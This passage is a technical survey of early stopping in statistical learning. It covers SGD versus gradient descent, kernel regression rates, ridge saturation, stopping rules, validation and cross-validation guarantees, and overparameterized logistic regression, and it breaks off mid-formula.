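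Gradient descent can do far better than one-pass SGD because it can take more steps. In an example with two directions, with eigenvalues 1 and $1/n$, all the signal is in the weak direction. The true weight there is $\sqrt n$, so the signal contributes a variance of 1 to the labels. One pass of SGD with the largest step size allowed fits only a fraction of about $1/(2\log n)$ of that weight, so its excess risk stays near 1. Gradient descent run to convergence has an excess risk of about $2\sigma^2/n$, because there are only two weights to estimate.

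Wu and colleagues were surprised to find that one-pass SGD can also beat stopped gradient descent. Each example is new when SGD reaches it, so the gradient on that example is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population risk. On average over the sample, SGD therefore follows the path of gradient descent on the population risk, and the unfitted part of a strong direction shrinks exponentially. Gradient descent uses the same $n$ inputs at every step. However long it runs, the tail acts as a penalty of size $\frac1n\sum_{i>k}\mu_i$, which leaves a fixed part of the signal unfitted. Wu and colleagues proved that, up to constants, the excess risk of gradient descent at every stopping time is at least the bias of the minimum-norm interpolator.

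Their hard example has one moderately strong direction and a vast, flat tail. With $d\ge n^2$ directions, let

$$\mu_1=n^{-0.9},\qquad \mu_2=\dots=\mu_d=\frac1d,\qquad w^*=(n^{0.45},0,\dots,0).$$

The signal contributes a variance of $n^{0.9}\cdot n^{-0.9}=1$ to the labels. The tail eigenvalues sum to almost 1, so they create a penalty of about $1/n$. Dividing this by $\mu_1$ gives $n^{-0.1}$, which is roughly the fraction of the weight that gradient descent can never fit. Squaring that fraction gives an excess risk of order at least $n^{-0.2}$, whatever the step size and stopping time. For SGD the unfitted fraction is roughly $\exp(-n^{0.1}/(2\log n))$, which eventually falls faster than any power of $n$, and the excess risk is of order $(\log n)/n$.

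The example holds even without label noise. In that case, least squares would recover the true weights exactly if there were no more weights than examples. Here there are more, so least squares fits part of the signal with the tail and does not recover the true weights.

However, the separation appears only at unrealistically large sample sizes. At a million examples, $n^{0.1}$ is about 4 and $\log n$ is about 14, so one pass of SGD has hardly begun to fit the signal. If we keep only the leading terms and use these step sizes, SGD overtakes gradient descent at around $10^{30}$ examples. The theorem proves that no universal guarantee can place gradient descent within a constant factor of SGD, but it gives no reason to expect SGD to do better on a data set of realistic size with this spectrum.

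Wu and colleagues also found a condition under which gradient descent is never worse than SGD by more than a constant factor. For some constant $C$ and every threshold $\mu$ below $\mu_1$, the spectrum must satisfy

$$\frac1\mu\sum_{\mu_i<\mu}\mu_i\;\le\;C\cdot\#\{i:\mu_i>\mu\}.$$

The condition requires the eigenvalues below the threshold to sum to at most a constant times the threshold times the number of eigenvalues above it. This excludes spectra with a few large eigenvalues and a heavy tail. Exponentially decaying spectra and power laws $i^{-a}$ with $a>1$ satisfy the condition, and on some power-law problems gradient descent is polynomially better than SGD. The hard example violates it because, when the threshold is just below $n^{-0.9}$, only one eigenvalue lies above it and the tail sums to about $n^{0.9}$ times the threshold. The slowly decaying spectrum $1/(i\log^2 i)$ also violates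 it. Both of these spectra permit benign overfitting, which the condition essentially rules out. The guarantee comparing gradient descent with SGD therefore covers the problems on which training to convergence is harmful and stopping matters most.

Multi-epoch SGD, which makes several full passes through the data, becomes one-pass SGD when stopped after the first epoch and approaches gradient flow as its step size shrinks. With the right settings, it is therefore at least as good as either gradient descent or one-pass SGD, and so never worse than ridge regression by more than a constant factor. The order in which it reuses the data matters, because SGD that samples examples with replacement is known to be no better than gradient descent. It is an open question whether multiple epochs can improve on the better of gradient descent and one-pass SGD.

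## Kernel regression: optimal rates and rules for when to stop

A linear method can fit a curve if it works on features of the input, such as $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$. Kernel methods use a very long, often infinite, list of features without writing it down. This works because gradient descent on the squared loss needs only the inner products between the feature lists of pairs of inputs, and a kernel $k(x,x')$ gives this inner product directly. The Gaussian kernel $e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, for example, is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones, so it also measures similarity.

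Written in terms of the predictor, gradient descent from zero becomes

$$f_{t+1}=f_t-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f_t(X_i)-Y_i\big)\,k(\cdot,X_i).$$

Each gradient descent step adds a copy of the kernel centred at each training input, with a weight proportional to the current error there. The predictor is therefore a weighted sum of $n$ kernel copies, so a computer needs to store only $n$ weights, even if there are infinitely many features.

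The functions that have a weight vector of finite norm form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and the norm of each function is that of its smallest weight vector. For the kernel $\min(x,x')$ on $[0,1]$, the space consists of functions with $f(0)=0$ and a finite squared norm $\int f'(x)^2dx$, so a function with a small norm can be steep only over short intervals. The Gaussian kernel has a much smaller space, in which every function is infinitely differentiable.

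Kernels with infinitely many features can usually fit every label exactly, including the noise. As in ordinary least squares, gradient descent fits a fraction $1-e^{-st}$ of each direction by time $t$, where $s$ is the direction's eigenvalue. Stopping early therefore leaves directions with small $s$ mostly unfitted. For these kernels, the rate at which the excess risk can fall as $n$ grows depends on the target function and the kernel.

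### Smoothness and capacity

In kernel regression, the directions are the eigenfunctions $\varphi_1,\varphi_2,\dots$ of the features' population covariance, scaled to mean square 1, with eigenvalues $\mu_1\ge\mu_2\ge\dots$. For the kernel $\min(x,x')$ and evenly spread inputs, the eigenfunctions are sine waves and $\mu_j=1/(\pi^2(j-\tfrac12)^2)$. The slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, so gradient descent learns the broad shape of the target before its fine detail.

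The source condition describes the smoothness of the target $f^*$ relative to the kernel. For some $\beta>0$,

$$f^*=\sum_j \mu_j^{\beta}g_j\varphi_j,\qquad \sum_j g_j^2\le R^2.$$

A larger $\beta$ requires the target's coefficients to be smaller in directions where the kernel's eigenvalues are small. At $\beta=\tfrac12$ the target must lie in the RKHS, and smaller values of $\beta$ allow rougher targets outside it.

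The capacity condition limits the number of directions strong enough for the predictor to use. For some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and every $\lambda>0$,

$$\sum_j\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\lambda}\le C\lambda^{-\gamma}.$$

The left side is an effective dimension, like the one in the least-squares bounds. Eigenvalues that decay like $j^{-1/\gamma}$ satisfy the condition, so the kernel $\min(x,x')$ satisfies it with $\gamma=\tfrac12$. Every bounded kernel satisfies it with $\gamma=1$.

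### The path on the sample and the path on the population

Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007), in *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, compared gradient descent on the sample with an ideal version that nobody can run, gradient descent on the population risk:

$$h_{t+1}=h_t-\eta L(h_t-f^*),$$

where $L$ multiplies the coefficient of each $\varphi_j$ by $\mu_j$. Both paths start at zero. The population path converges to $f^*$, while the sample path drifts away from it and usually ends at a function that fits the noise. If $\|\cdot\|$ is the root mean square over new inputs, the triangle inequality gives

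$$\|f_t-f^*\|\le\|f_t-h_t\|+\|h_t-f^*\|.$$

The distance $\|h_t-f^*\|$ is the bias. In direction $j$ the population path leaves at most the fraction $e^{-\eta t\mu_j}$ of the coefficient $\mu_j^\beta g_j$ unfitted. The product $\mu^\beta e^{-\eta t\mu}$ is largest at $\mu=\beta/(\eta t)$, which gives

$$\|h_t-f^*\|\le R\Big(\frac{\beta}{e\,\eta t}\Big)^{\beta}.$$

The bias therefore falls at least as fast as $t^{-\beta}$.

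The distance between the two paths is the sample error. At each step, the sample gradient differs from the population gradient by an amount of order $\sqrt{t/n}$ in the RKHS norm, where the $\sqrt t$ allows for growth in the predictor's norm. The update by $L$ never enlarges an existing difference, so these discrepancies add up without being amplified. Yao and colleagues bounded their total effect on the predictions by a constant times $t/\sqrt n$.

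Setting $t/\sqrt n$ equal to $t^{-\beta}$ gives the stopping time $n^{1/(2\beta+2)}$. Squaring either term at that time gives an excess risk of order $n^{-\beta/(\beta+1)}$. With $n=10{,}000$, $\beta=1$ and all constants set to 1, training stops after 10 steps with an excess risk of 0.01. Step sizes that shrink during training delay stopping but do not change the rate. Yao and colleagues called their rates suboptimal and expected improvements, mainly from a sharper bound on the sample error.

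### The optimal rate

The bound $t/\sqrt n$ allows for discrepancies that push in the same harmful direction at every step. Counting directions gives a better estimate. By step $t$, gradient descent has largely fitted the directions with eigenvalues above $1/(\eta t)$, and the capacity condition limits their number to about $(\eta t)^\gamma$. Each fitted direction contributes about $\sigma^2/n$ of variance, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise. The squared sample error is therefore of order $(\eta t)^\gamma/n$ instead of $t^2/n$. Lin and Cevher (2018), in *Optimal Convergence for Distributed Learning with Stochastic Gradient Methods and Spectral Algorithms*, give the balance in this form:

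$$\text{excess risk}\;\lesssim\;(\eta t)^{-2\beta}+\frac{(\eta t)^{\gamma}}{n}.$$

The two terms are equal when $\eta t=n^{1/(2\beta+\gamma)}$, and the excess risk is then of order

$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+\gamma)}.$$

For $n=10{,}000$, $\beta=1$, $\gamma=\tfrac12$ and all constants set to 1, the stopping time is $n^{0.4}\approx40$ steps of size 1 and the rate is $n^{-0.8}\approx0.0006$. By then gradient descent has fitted about six directions. With less label noise, the variance grows more slowly, so the best stopping time is later.

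This is the minimax rate under the two conditions. Take a kernel whose RKHS consists of the functions of $d$ inputs with $s$ square-integrable derivatives, where $s>d/2$. Its capacity is $\gamma=d/(2s)$, and a target with $p$ derivatives has $\beta=p/(2s)$, apart from conditions at the boundary. Substituting these values gives $n^{-2p/(2p+d)}$, which is Stone's rate for smooth functions. Kernel gradient descent thus attains the best possible rate for such targets, but that rate still slows as $d$ grows.

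The counting argument is exact only if the sample and population covariances share their eigenvectors, which they do not when the inputs are random. Proofs for random inputs show that the two covariances act almost alike on all directions that training has had time to fit. Bauer, Pereverzev and Rosasco did this for targets in the RKHS without using capacity, and Caponnetto and Yao included it. For targets outside the RKHS, earlier proofs of the optimal rate needed extra unlabelled data. Lin and Rosasco (2016), in *Optimal Rates for Multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Methods*, proved that gradient descent with a constant step size attains the rate without these data, up to logarithmic factors, whenever $2\beta+\gamma>1$. Lin and Cevher later removed the logarithmic factors.

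If $2\beta+\gamma\le1$, the balance would require at least $n$ steps. Beyond that point the sample covariance is no longer reliable in the directions being fitted, and the general guarantee is only $n^{-2\beta}$, up to logarithms. *Statistical Optimality of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Hard Learning Problems through Multiple Passes* (2018) improves on this when functions in a somewhat larger space than the RKHS are also bounded. If a parameter $\nu<1$ measures how much larger that space is, SGD can take about $n^{1/\nu}$ single-example steps, or several passes through the data, and reach $n^{-2\beta/\nu}$. According to *On the Optimality of Misspecified Spectral Algorithms* (2023), the theory for targets outside the RKHS was still incomplete.

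Multi-pass SGD reaches the same optimal rate as gradient descent. Lin and Rosasco show that with one data point per update and a step size of order $1/n$, it needs about $n^{1/(2\beta+\gamma)}$ passes, or 40 in the example. A larger step size, of order $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+\gamma)}$, reduces this to about six passes, but it depends on the unknown $\beta$ and $\gamma$, so tuning it may require several training runs.

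### Why ridge saturates and gradient descent does not

Kernel ridge regression, which penalises the squared RKHS norm, attains the same rate only up to $\beta=1$. Ridge leaves the fraction $\lambda/(\mu_j+\lambda)$ of each coefficient unfitted, so the remaining signal in direction $j$ is

$$\frac{\lambda\,\mu_j^{\beta}}{\mu_j+\lambda}\,g_j.$$

For $\beta\le1$ this is at most $\lambda^\beta|g_j|$, so a smoother target has a smaller bias. For $\beta>1$ the bound is largest in the strongest direction, where it is roughly proportional to $\lambda$ however smooth the target is, so the squared bias falls only like $\lambda^2$. Balancing this against a variance of order $\lambda^{-\gamma}/n$ gives a rate of $n^{-2/(2+\gamma)}$, which further smoothness does not improve. Gradient descent shrinks the unfitted part of a strong direction exponentially, so its squared bias keeps falling like $(\eta t)^{-2\beta}$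 for every $\beta$.

With $n=10{,}000$, $\gamma=\tfrac12$ and all constants set to 1, the rates give these values:

| $\beta$ | Stopping time $\eta t$ | Excess risk, gradient descent | Excess risk, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 464 | 0.0022 | 0.0022 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.00063 | 0.00063 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 0.00028 | 0.00063 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.00017 | 0.00063 |

An upper bound for ridge does not prove that ridge is worse, since a better analysis might close the gap. *On the Saturation Effect of Kernel Ridge Regression* (Li, Zhang and Lin, 2024) settled this decades-old question by proving a lower bound. For any sequence of penalties that tends to zero, the excess risk of ridge is at least a constant times $n^{-2/(2+\gamma)}$ with high probability once $n$ is large. The bound holds for every fixed nonzero target with $\beta\ge1$, whereas minimax lower bounds concern only the worst target in a class. The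 result assumes label noise at almost every input, a kernel with a mild degree of continuity, and eigenvalues of exact order $j^{-1/\gamma}$.

Fitting ridge regression again to the residuals of the first fit squares the unfitted fraction and moves the saturation point from $\beta=1$ to $\beta=2$. Lin and Cevher list this variant as ridge with bias correction. More repetitions move the saturation point further. Gradient descent, which makes many small corrections of this kind, has no saturation point.

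Ridge can also saturate at smaller $\beta$. *On the Saturation Effects of Spectral Algorithms in Large Dimensions* (2025) studies problems in which $n$ grows like a power of the input dimension. When $\beta>\tfrac12$, ridge can fall short of the minimax rate for some of these powers, while kernel gradient flow stays optimal up to logarithmic factors. In an experiment with a very smooth target, *Optimal Confidence Band for Kernel Gradient Flow Estimator* (2026) also reports a smaller maximum error over all inputs for gradient flow than for ridge.

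### Boosting

Boosting builds a predictor by repeatedly fitting a simple model, called a weak learner, to the mistakes of the current predictor and adding a multiple of the fitted model to that predictor. With squared loss, the mistakes are the residuals, and the method is called L2Boost. Yao and colleagues point out that kernel gradient descent is a form of L2Boost in which the weak learners are the kernel functions $k(\cdot,X_i)$.

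Boosting with early stopping has the same kind of guarantees. In 2003, Peter Bühlmann and Bin Yu proved optimal error bounds for L2Boost with early stopping when the inputs are fixed. Tong Zhang and Yu analyzed early stopping for general convex losses in 2005. For classification, Wenxin Jiang proved in 2004 that AdaBoost, which gives more weight to examples it has misclassified, is consistent if it stops at a suitable time. AdaBoost does eventually overfit, but only after running for a long time.

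Bühlmann and Yu's stopping time is an oracle stopping time, and so is $n^{1/(2\beta+\gamma)}$, because $\beta$ describes the unknown target function. A usable guarantee needs a stopping rule computable from the data.

### A rule from the kernel matrix

Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, derived such a rule for targets in the RKHS with norm at most 1. They start from the kernel matrix, whose entries are $k(X_i,X_j)/n$, and its eigenvalues $\hat\mu_1,\dots,\hat\mu_n$. Let $T$ be the sum of the step sizes so far. The squared bias at the training inputs is at most $1/(eT)$, and the variance is, up to a constant, at most

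$$V(T)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\min(1,\,T\hat\mu_i).$$

The bias bound falls as $T$ grows and $V(T)$ rises. Training stops at the last step before

$$V(T)>\frac{1}{4e^2\,T}.$$

Raskutti and colleagues write this condition in terms of a local Rademacher complexity. Rademacher complexity measures how well the functions in a class can match random labels of $+1$ and $-1$, and the local version includes only functions close to zero.

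For the kernel $\min(x,x')$ with 10,000 examples, $\sigma=1$ and steps of size 1, the rule stops after about 65 steps. The theorem then bounds the mean squared error at the training inputs by $4/(eT)\approx0.023$. The paper's test function, $|x-\tfrac12|-\tfrac12$, has norm 1 and a mean square of 0.083, so the bound is well below the error of predicting zero everywhere.

The bound $4/(eT)$ holds with high probability at every step up to the stopping time. After the stopping time, the expected error is at least $V(T)/4$, which keeps growing, so training much longer increases the error. For random inputs, the stopped predictor has expected excess risk of order $(\sigma^2/n)^{1/(1+\gamma)}$ when the kernel's eigenvalues decay like $j^{-1/\gamma}$. This is the minimax rate for targets in the RKHS, and it equals $n^{-2/3}$ for the kernel $\min(x,x')$.

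In simulations with this kernel and test function, Raskutti and colleagues compared their stopping rule with three others on samples of 10 to 300 examples, with 10,000 repetitions for each size. The first trains on half the data and stops when the error on the other half first rises. The second minimises Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which corrects the training error for the amount of fitted noise. The third is an oracle that uses the true error, so it cannot be computed in practice. Above 50 examples, their rule had a lower error than the first two, even though it had to estimate $\sigma^2$.

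The rule uses the labels only to estimate $\sigma^2$, so the stopping time cannot adapt to a smoother target. If $\beta=1$ and the kernel is $\min(x,x')$, the best stopping time is of order $n^{2/5}$, but the rule stops at order $n^{2/3}$. By then the variance alone is of order $n^{-2/3}$, although an error of order $n^{-4/5}$ was attainable. Raskutti and colleagues also left open how well the rule works when the target is outside the assumed RKHS.

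Other researchers have extended this approach. *Early stopping for kernel boosting algorithms* (2017) applies local complexities to boosting. In *Adaptive Stopping Rule for Kernel-based Gradient Descent Algorithms*, Chang and colleagues (2020) use an empirical effective dimension to assess the change between iterates, and prove that their rule attains optimal learning rates.

Kanade, Rebeschini and Vaškevičius (2023), in *The statistical complexity of early-stopped mirror descent*, drop the assumption that the model is correct and require only bounded data. Standard localisation arguments for an ERM rely on the ERM lying in the chosen class and having training error no larger than that of the best predictor $g$ in the class. But a stopped iterate may have left the class by the time its training error is that low.

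They replaced these facts with an identity for the squared loss. If $w_t$ follows gradient flow and $w'$ is the weight vector of $g$, then

$$-\frac12\frac{d}{dt}\|w_t-w'\|^2=\hat L_n(f_t)-\hat L_n(g)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f_t(X_i)-g(X_i)\big)^2.$$

While the right side exceeds $\varepsilon$, the weights move closer to $w'$. Because they start at zero and a squared distance cannot be negative, this can last only until time $\|w'\|^2/(2\varepsilon)$. At some moment before then, the right side is at most $\varepsilon$ and the weights have never been further from $w'$ than at the start. These two conditions are enough to bound the excess risk through a version of Rademacher complexity that subtracts a multiple of each function's mean square. The stopping time depends on the unknown $g$, so in practice a user would choose it by cross-validation.

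The same argument covers mirror descent, a family of algorithms that measure distance between weight vectors in other ways. In a simulation by Kanade and colleagues with 200 examples and 100 weights, ten of them nonzero, a version of mirror descent suited to sparse weights reached a lowest excess risk nearly ten times smaller than that of gradient descent.

### Rules based on the residuals

The discrepancy principle, which comes from the theory of inverse problems, stops training when the average squared residual has fallen to the noise variance $\sigma^2$. Fitting more closely than that means fitting noise. The argument is easy to check at fixed inputs. If $a_i$ is the unfitted fraction in direction $i$, the expected average squared residual is the squared bias plus $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_i a_i^2$. It equals $\sigma^2$ when

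$$\text{bias}^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n(1-a_i^2).$$

The right side is at least as large as the variance, $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_i(1-a_i)^2$, and is of the same order for common kernels, so the rule balances bias against variance. Unlike the rule computed from the kernel matrix, it depends on how easily the labels can be fitted.

Its weakness is that the residuals are random. With Gaussian noise, the average of $n$ squared noise terms has mean $\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sigma^2\sqrt{2/n}$. For 10,000 examples and $\sigma=1$, this standard deviation is 0.014, more than twenty times the excess risk of 0.0006 in the earlier example. Most of this variation comes from weak directions that training has barely fitted. *Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels* (2020) reduces the variation by giving those directions less weight in the residual.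 The resulting rule attains minimax rates for several types of kernel when the target lies in the RKHS.

Bernhard Stankewitz proved a similar result in 2024 for a form of L2Boost in linear models with more variables than examples. Each boosting step adds the variable most correlated with the residuals and refits the weights. Training stops when the average squared residual falls below an estimate of the noise level plus a correction that grows with the number of steps. The stopped predictor keeps the optimal rate. The rule uses only the steps taken so far, so the whole path doesn't have to be computed before choosing a stopping point.

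### A stopping time computed before training

Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with $L_1$-norm*, compute a stopping time for linear models without running gradient descent at all. They bound the expected absolute error of a predictor with weights $w$ by

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|w\cdot X_i-Y_i|+\frac{2C\|w\|}{\sqrt n}+\text{a term for confidence},$$

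where $C^2$ bounds the expected squared norm of an input. During gradient flow from zero, the training error tends to fall and the norm of the weights tends to grow. Their target is the first time at which the sum of these two terms stops falling.

Gradient flow on a linear model has an explicit solution, so this time solves an equation in the eigenvalues of the data and the initial errors. A rough approximation is

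$$t^+\approx\frac{1}{\lambda_1}\ln\frac{\Gamma}{\Omega},$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue, $\Gamma$ collects the contributions of the few large eigenvalues, and $\Omega$ combines those of the many small ones with the growth of the norm. The ratio resembles a signal-to-noise ratio. The exact version of $t^+$ is never later than the first minimum of the bound, and equals it if certain terms keep their signs until then.

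The rule doesn't require knowing the noise variance or assuming a particular data distribution. But it minimises an upper bound on the population risk, and if the bound is loose, its minimum can be far from that of the risk itself. Hoang and colleagues checked the rule's agreement with a test set on example problems, including handwritten digits, where they trained only a linear layer on top of fixed network features. The method suits models with no more weights than training examples. With more weights, the loss can fall again later in training, so stopping at the first minimum may be a mistake.

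### The guarantee from a held-out set

Choosing the checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, with the lowest validation error has a guarantee that applies to any model. Suppose training produces $K$ checkpoints without using the $m$ validation examples, and every loss lies between 0 and 1. Write $L_k$ for the population risk of checkpoint $k$ and $V_k$ for its average validation loss. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expectation, gives

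$$P\big(|V_k-L_k|>\varepsilon\big)\le2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

The probability that this happens for at least one checkpoint is at most $2Ke^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, all $K$ validation errors are therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the true risks. Let $\hat k$ be the checkpoint with the lowest validation error and $k^*$ the one with the lowest risk. Then

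$$L_{\hat k}\le V_{\hat k}+\varepsilon\le V_{k^*}+\varepsilon\le L_{k^*}+2\varepsilon.$$

For 100 checkpoints, 10,000 validation examples and $\delta=0.05$, the bound $2\varepsilon$ on the excess risk is about 0.041. In classification, the chosen checkpoint's error rate is then at most 4.1 percentage points above that of the best one. The validation error also estimates the risk of the chosen checkpoint to within 0.020. Increasing the number of checkpoints $K$ to 10,000 raises the bound only to 0.051.

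The derivation makes no assumption about the architecture, the optimiser or the shape of the loss, so it covers even the largest neural networks. But it compares the chosen checkpoint only with others on the same path, and does not show that any of them is good. It also fails if earlier validation results influence the training, because the checkpoints then depend on the validation set. This happens, for example, when an engineer looks at validation errors, adjusts the step size and trains again.

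For squared loss with bounded labels and predictions, the bound of 0.041 on the error added by choosing a checkpoint on held-out data, which far exceeds a kernel rate of 0.0006, is too pessimistic. Two predictors that are both close to the target have nearly equal losses on most examples, so the difference between their validation errors varies little. A sharper inequality then bounds the added error by a term of order $\ln(K/\delta)/m$ plus a multiple of the best checkpoint's excess risk. Lin and Rosasco note that an argument of this kind lets hold-out tuning reach the same rate as the oracle stopping time. Splitting the data does increase the constant, by a factor of 1.74 when the rate is $n^{-4/5}$ and half the examples are used for training.

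The guarantee applies to choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation error among all checkpoints. Stopping at the first rise in validation error, as in the simulations of Raskutti and colleagues, is riskier because a chance fluctuation can end training too soon. Lutz Prechelt studied this problem for neural networks in the 1990s. Because validation curves often have several local minima, he proposed rules that stop later, such as when the error exceeds its lowest value so far by a set percentage.

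### Cross-validation along the path

Cross-validation avoids setting aside a large part of the data. Leave-one-out cross-validation trains $n$ times, each time without one example, and averages the squared errors on the omitted examples. Generalised cross-validation (GCV) is a cheap approximation that needs only one training run. If the fitted values after $t$ steps are $H_ty$, where $y$ is the vector of labels and $H_t$ a matrix that depends only on the inputs, then

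$$\text{GCV}(t)=\frac{\text{training error}}{\big(1-\operatorname{tr}(H_t)/n\big)^2}.$$

The trace, the sum of the fitted fractions over all directions, measures how flexible the fit is. For ridge regression, GCV estimates the risk consistently even when the number of weights $p$ grows in proportion to $n$. Because gradient descent follows ridge closely, one might expect GCV to be consistent along its path too.

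Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024), in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent*, proved that GCV fails to converge to the true risk at almost every training time as $n$ and $p$ grow in proportion and the step size shrinks. The proof assumes a favourable setting, with independent standard Gaussian features, a linear target and Gaussian noise.

The failure is worst when $p>n$, where GCV tends to infinity late in training while the true risk stays finite. GCV's denominator is the square of the average unfitted fraction over the $n$ sample directions, and its numerator behaves like the average of the squared fractions. Under ridge with a small penalty $\lambda$, all the unfitted fractions shrink in proportion to $\lambda$, so the ratio converges. Under gradient descent they shrink at different exponential rates, so a smaller and smaller share of the directions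 accounts for nearly all of what remains unfitted, and the average of the squares becomes arbitrarily large relative to the square of the average. In an example with 3,000 observations and 6,000 features, the GCV curve was far from the true risk, but leave-one-out followed it closely throughout training.

Patil and colleagues also proved that leave-one-out is consistent uniformly along the path, so stopping at the step that minimises it gives, in the limit, the same risk as the oracle's choice. This theorem needs much weaker assumptions: the target need not be linear, and the features may be correlated as long as they are linear combinations of independent variables with well-behaved tails. Leave-one-out would normally require training $n$ times, but for least squares Patil and colleagues found a shortcut that gives exactly the same estimates with less computation.

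Cross-validation with a few large folds does not have this property when $p$ grows with $n$. Each model trains on noticeably fewer examples than the final one, which biases the estimate of the final model's risk. A single validation split has the same bias if the user retrains on all the data for the chosen number of steps. The guarantee of $2\varepsilon$ covers only the saved checkpoint, and the best stopping time for the full sample may differ.

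## Logistic regression: stopping early against training to convergence

With more weights than examples, gradient descent on least squares converges to the minimum-norm interpolator. In the same setting, it does not converge for logistic regression, the standard linear method for predicting one of two categories, because the training loss has no minimiser. The weights keep growing for as long as training continues.

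Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, for example whether or not a borrower repays a loan. Logistic regression turns the score $w\cdot x$ into a probability that $y=+1$, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual label:

$$p_w(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot x}},\qquad \ell=\ln\big(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x}\big).$$

The logistic risk is the population risk under this loss. The error rate is the probability that the score has the wrong sign on a new example. The calibration error is the mean squared difference between the predicted and the true probability. If a well-calibrated model gives each of many loans a 70% chance of repayment, about 70% of them are repaid. Doubling all the weights does not change the error rate, but it moves the predicted probabilities closer to 0 or 1, which affects the other two measures.

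### Weights that never settle

A data set is linearly separable if some weight vector gives every training score the right sign. If the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as examples, the data are separable even when the labels are random, because least squares can fit the labels $+1$ and $-1$ exactly and so get every sign right. Repeatedly doubling a separating weight vector drives the training loss toward zero, but no weight vector reaches zero, so no ERM exists.

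With a single example, $x=1$ and $y=+1$, gradient flow follows $dw/dt=1/(1+e^w)$, which gives $w+e^w=t+1$. The weight grows without limit, but only like $\ln t$. It is about 6.9 at $t=1{,}000$ and 13.8 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction of the weights converges to the maximum-margin separator, the direction that maximises the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training input. Each example's term in the gradient is scaled by $1/(1+e^{m_i})$, where $m_i=y_i\,w\cdot x_i$. If the weights have norm 50 and two correctly classified examples lie at distances 0.1 and 0.2 from the boundary, then $m_i$ is 5 and 10 respectively, and the factor is about 150 times as large for the nearer example. Late in training, the nearest examples therefore dominate the gradient, and gradient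 descent turns the boundary away from them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this phase as mostly growth in the norm, with a slow rotation of the direction.

The rotation is very slow. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that with a fixed step size, the margin approaches its maximum at a rate of only $1/\ln t$. Halving the gap between the margin and its maximum therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. They also found that the margin does not converge to its maximum for losses that fall too slowly as the score grows.

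Classical bounds guarantee a low error rate for classifiers with a large margin, and *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses them to explain why converged gradient descent can generalize. Soudry and colleagues concluded that continuing to train after the training error reaches zero can help, even while the validation loss rises. But if the labels are noisy, a classifier that separates the training data must also fit the mislabelled examples, and its margin may be a poor predictor of its error on new data.

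### A stopping rule for noisy labels

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied this noisy case in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. Their inputs are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, whose eigenvalues $\mu_i$ have a finite sum $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$. The labels follow the logistic model with true weights $w^*$, so the problem is well-specified. The variance of the true score, $\sum_i\mu_i(w_i^*)^2$, must be finite, but the norm of $w^*$ can be infinite. As long as this variance stays bounded, even the true weights have an error rate above some positive constant. The number of dimensions may be infinite, and the interesting case is when it is at least $n$, which makes the training data separable.

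The stopping rule compares the training loss with that of a simplified version of the truth. Rank the directions by their contribution $\mu_i(w_i^*)^2$ to the variance of the true score, keep the true weights in the top $k$ directions, and set the rest to zero. Call the result $w^*_{(k)}$. Training stops at the first step $t$ at which

$$\hat L_n(w_t)\le\hat L_n(w^*_{(k)}).$$

If the step size is below a constant divided by roughly $1+\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the excess logistic risk is at most a constant times

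$$\ln\!\Big(\frac n\delta\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\max\{1,\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)\,\|w^*_{(k)}\|^2\}}{n}}+\sum_{i\text{ omitted}}\mu_i(w_i^*)^2.$$

The first term is the error from estimating the retained weights, and the second is the signal in the omitted directions. If $\mu_i=i^{-2}$ and every true weight is 1, then $w^*$ has infinite norm, $\|w^*_{(k)}\|^2=k$, and the omitted signal is about $1/k$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the best choice is $k=n^{1/3}$, which gives a rate of $n^{-1/3}$. With 1,000 examples, this choice retains ten directions and gives a bound of order 0.1.

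If $k$ grows slowly enough with $n$, both terms go to zero for every problem in this class. The risk bound also controls the other two measures, because

$$\text{excess error rate}\le2\sqrt{\text{calibration error}}\le\sqrt{2\cdot\text{excess logistic risk}}.$$

Early-stopped gradient descent is therefore consistent for the logistic risk and the error rate, and its predicted probabilities approach the true ones. *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (Ji, Li and Telgarsky, 2021) had shown the same for shallow ReLU networks.

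This first bound never falls faster than $1/\sqrt n$. A second theorem by Wu and colleagues improves on it when $w^*$ has a finite norm and training stops at the loss of $w^*$ itself, which tends to be later. If the largest eigenvalue is at most of constant size, and the trace and $\|w^*\|$ are at least of constant size, the excess risk is of order

$$\|w^*\|\Big(\frac kn+\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i>k}\mu_i}{n}}\Big)$$

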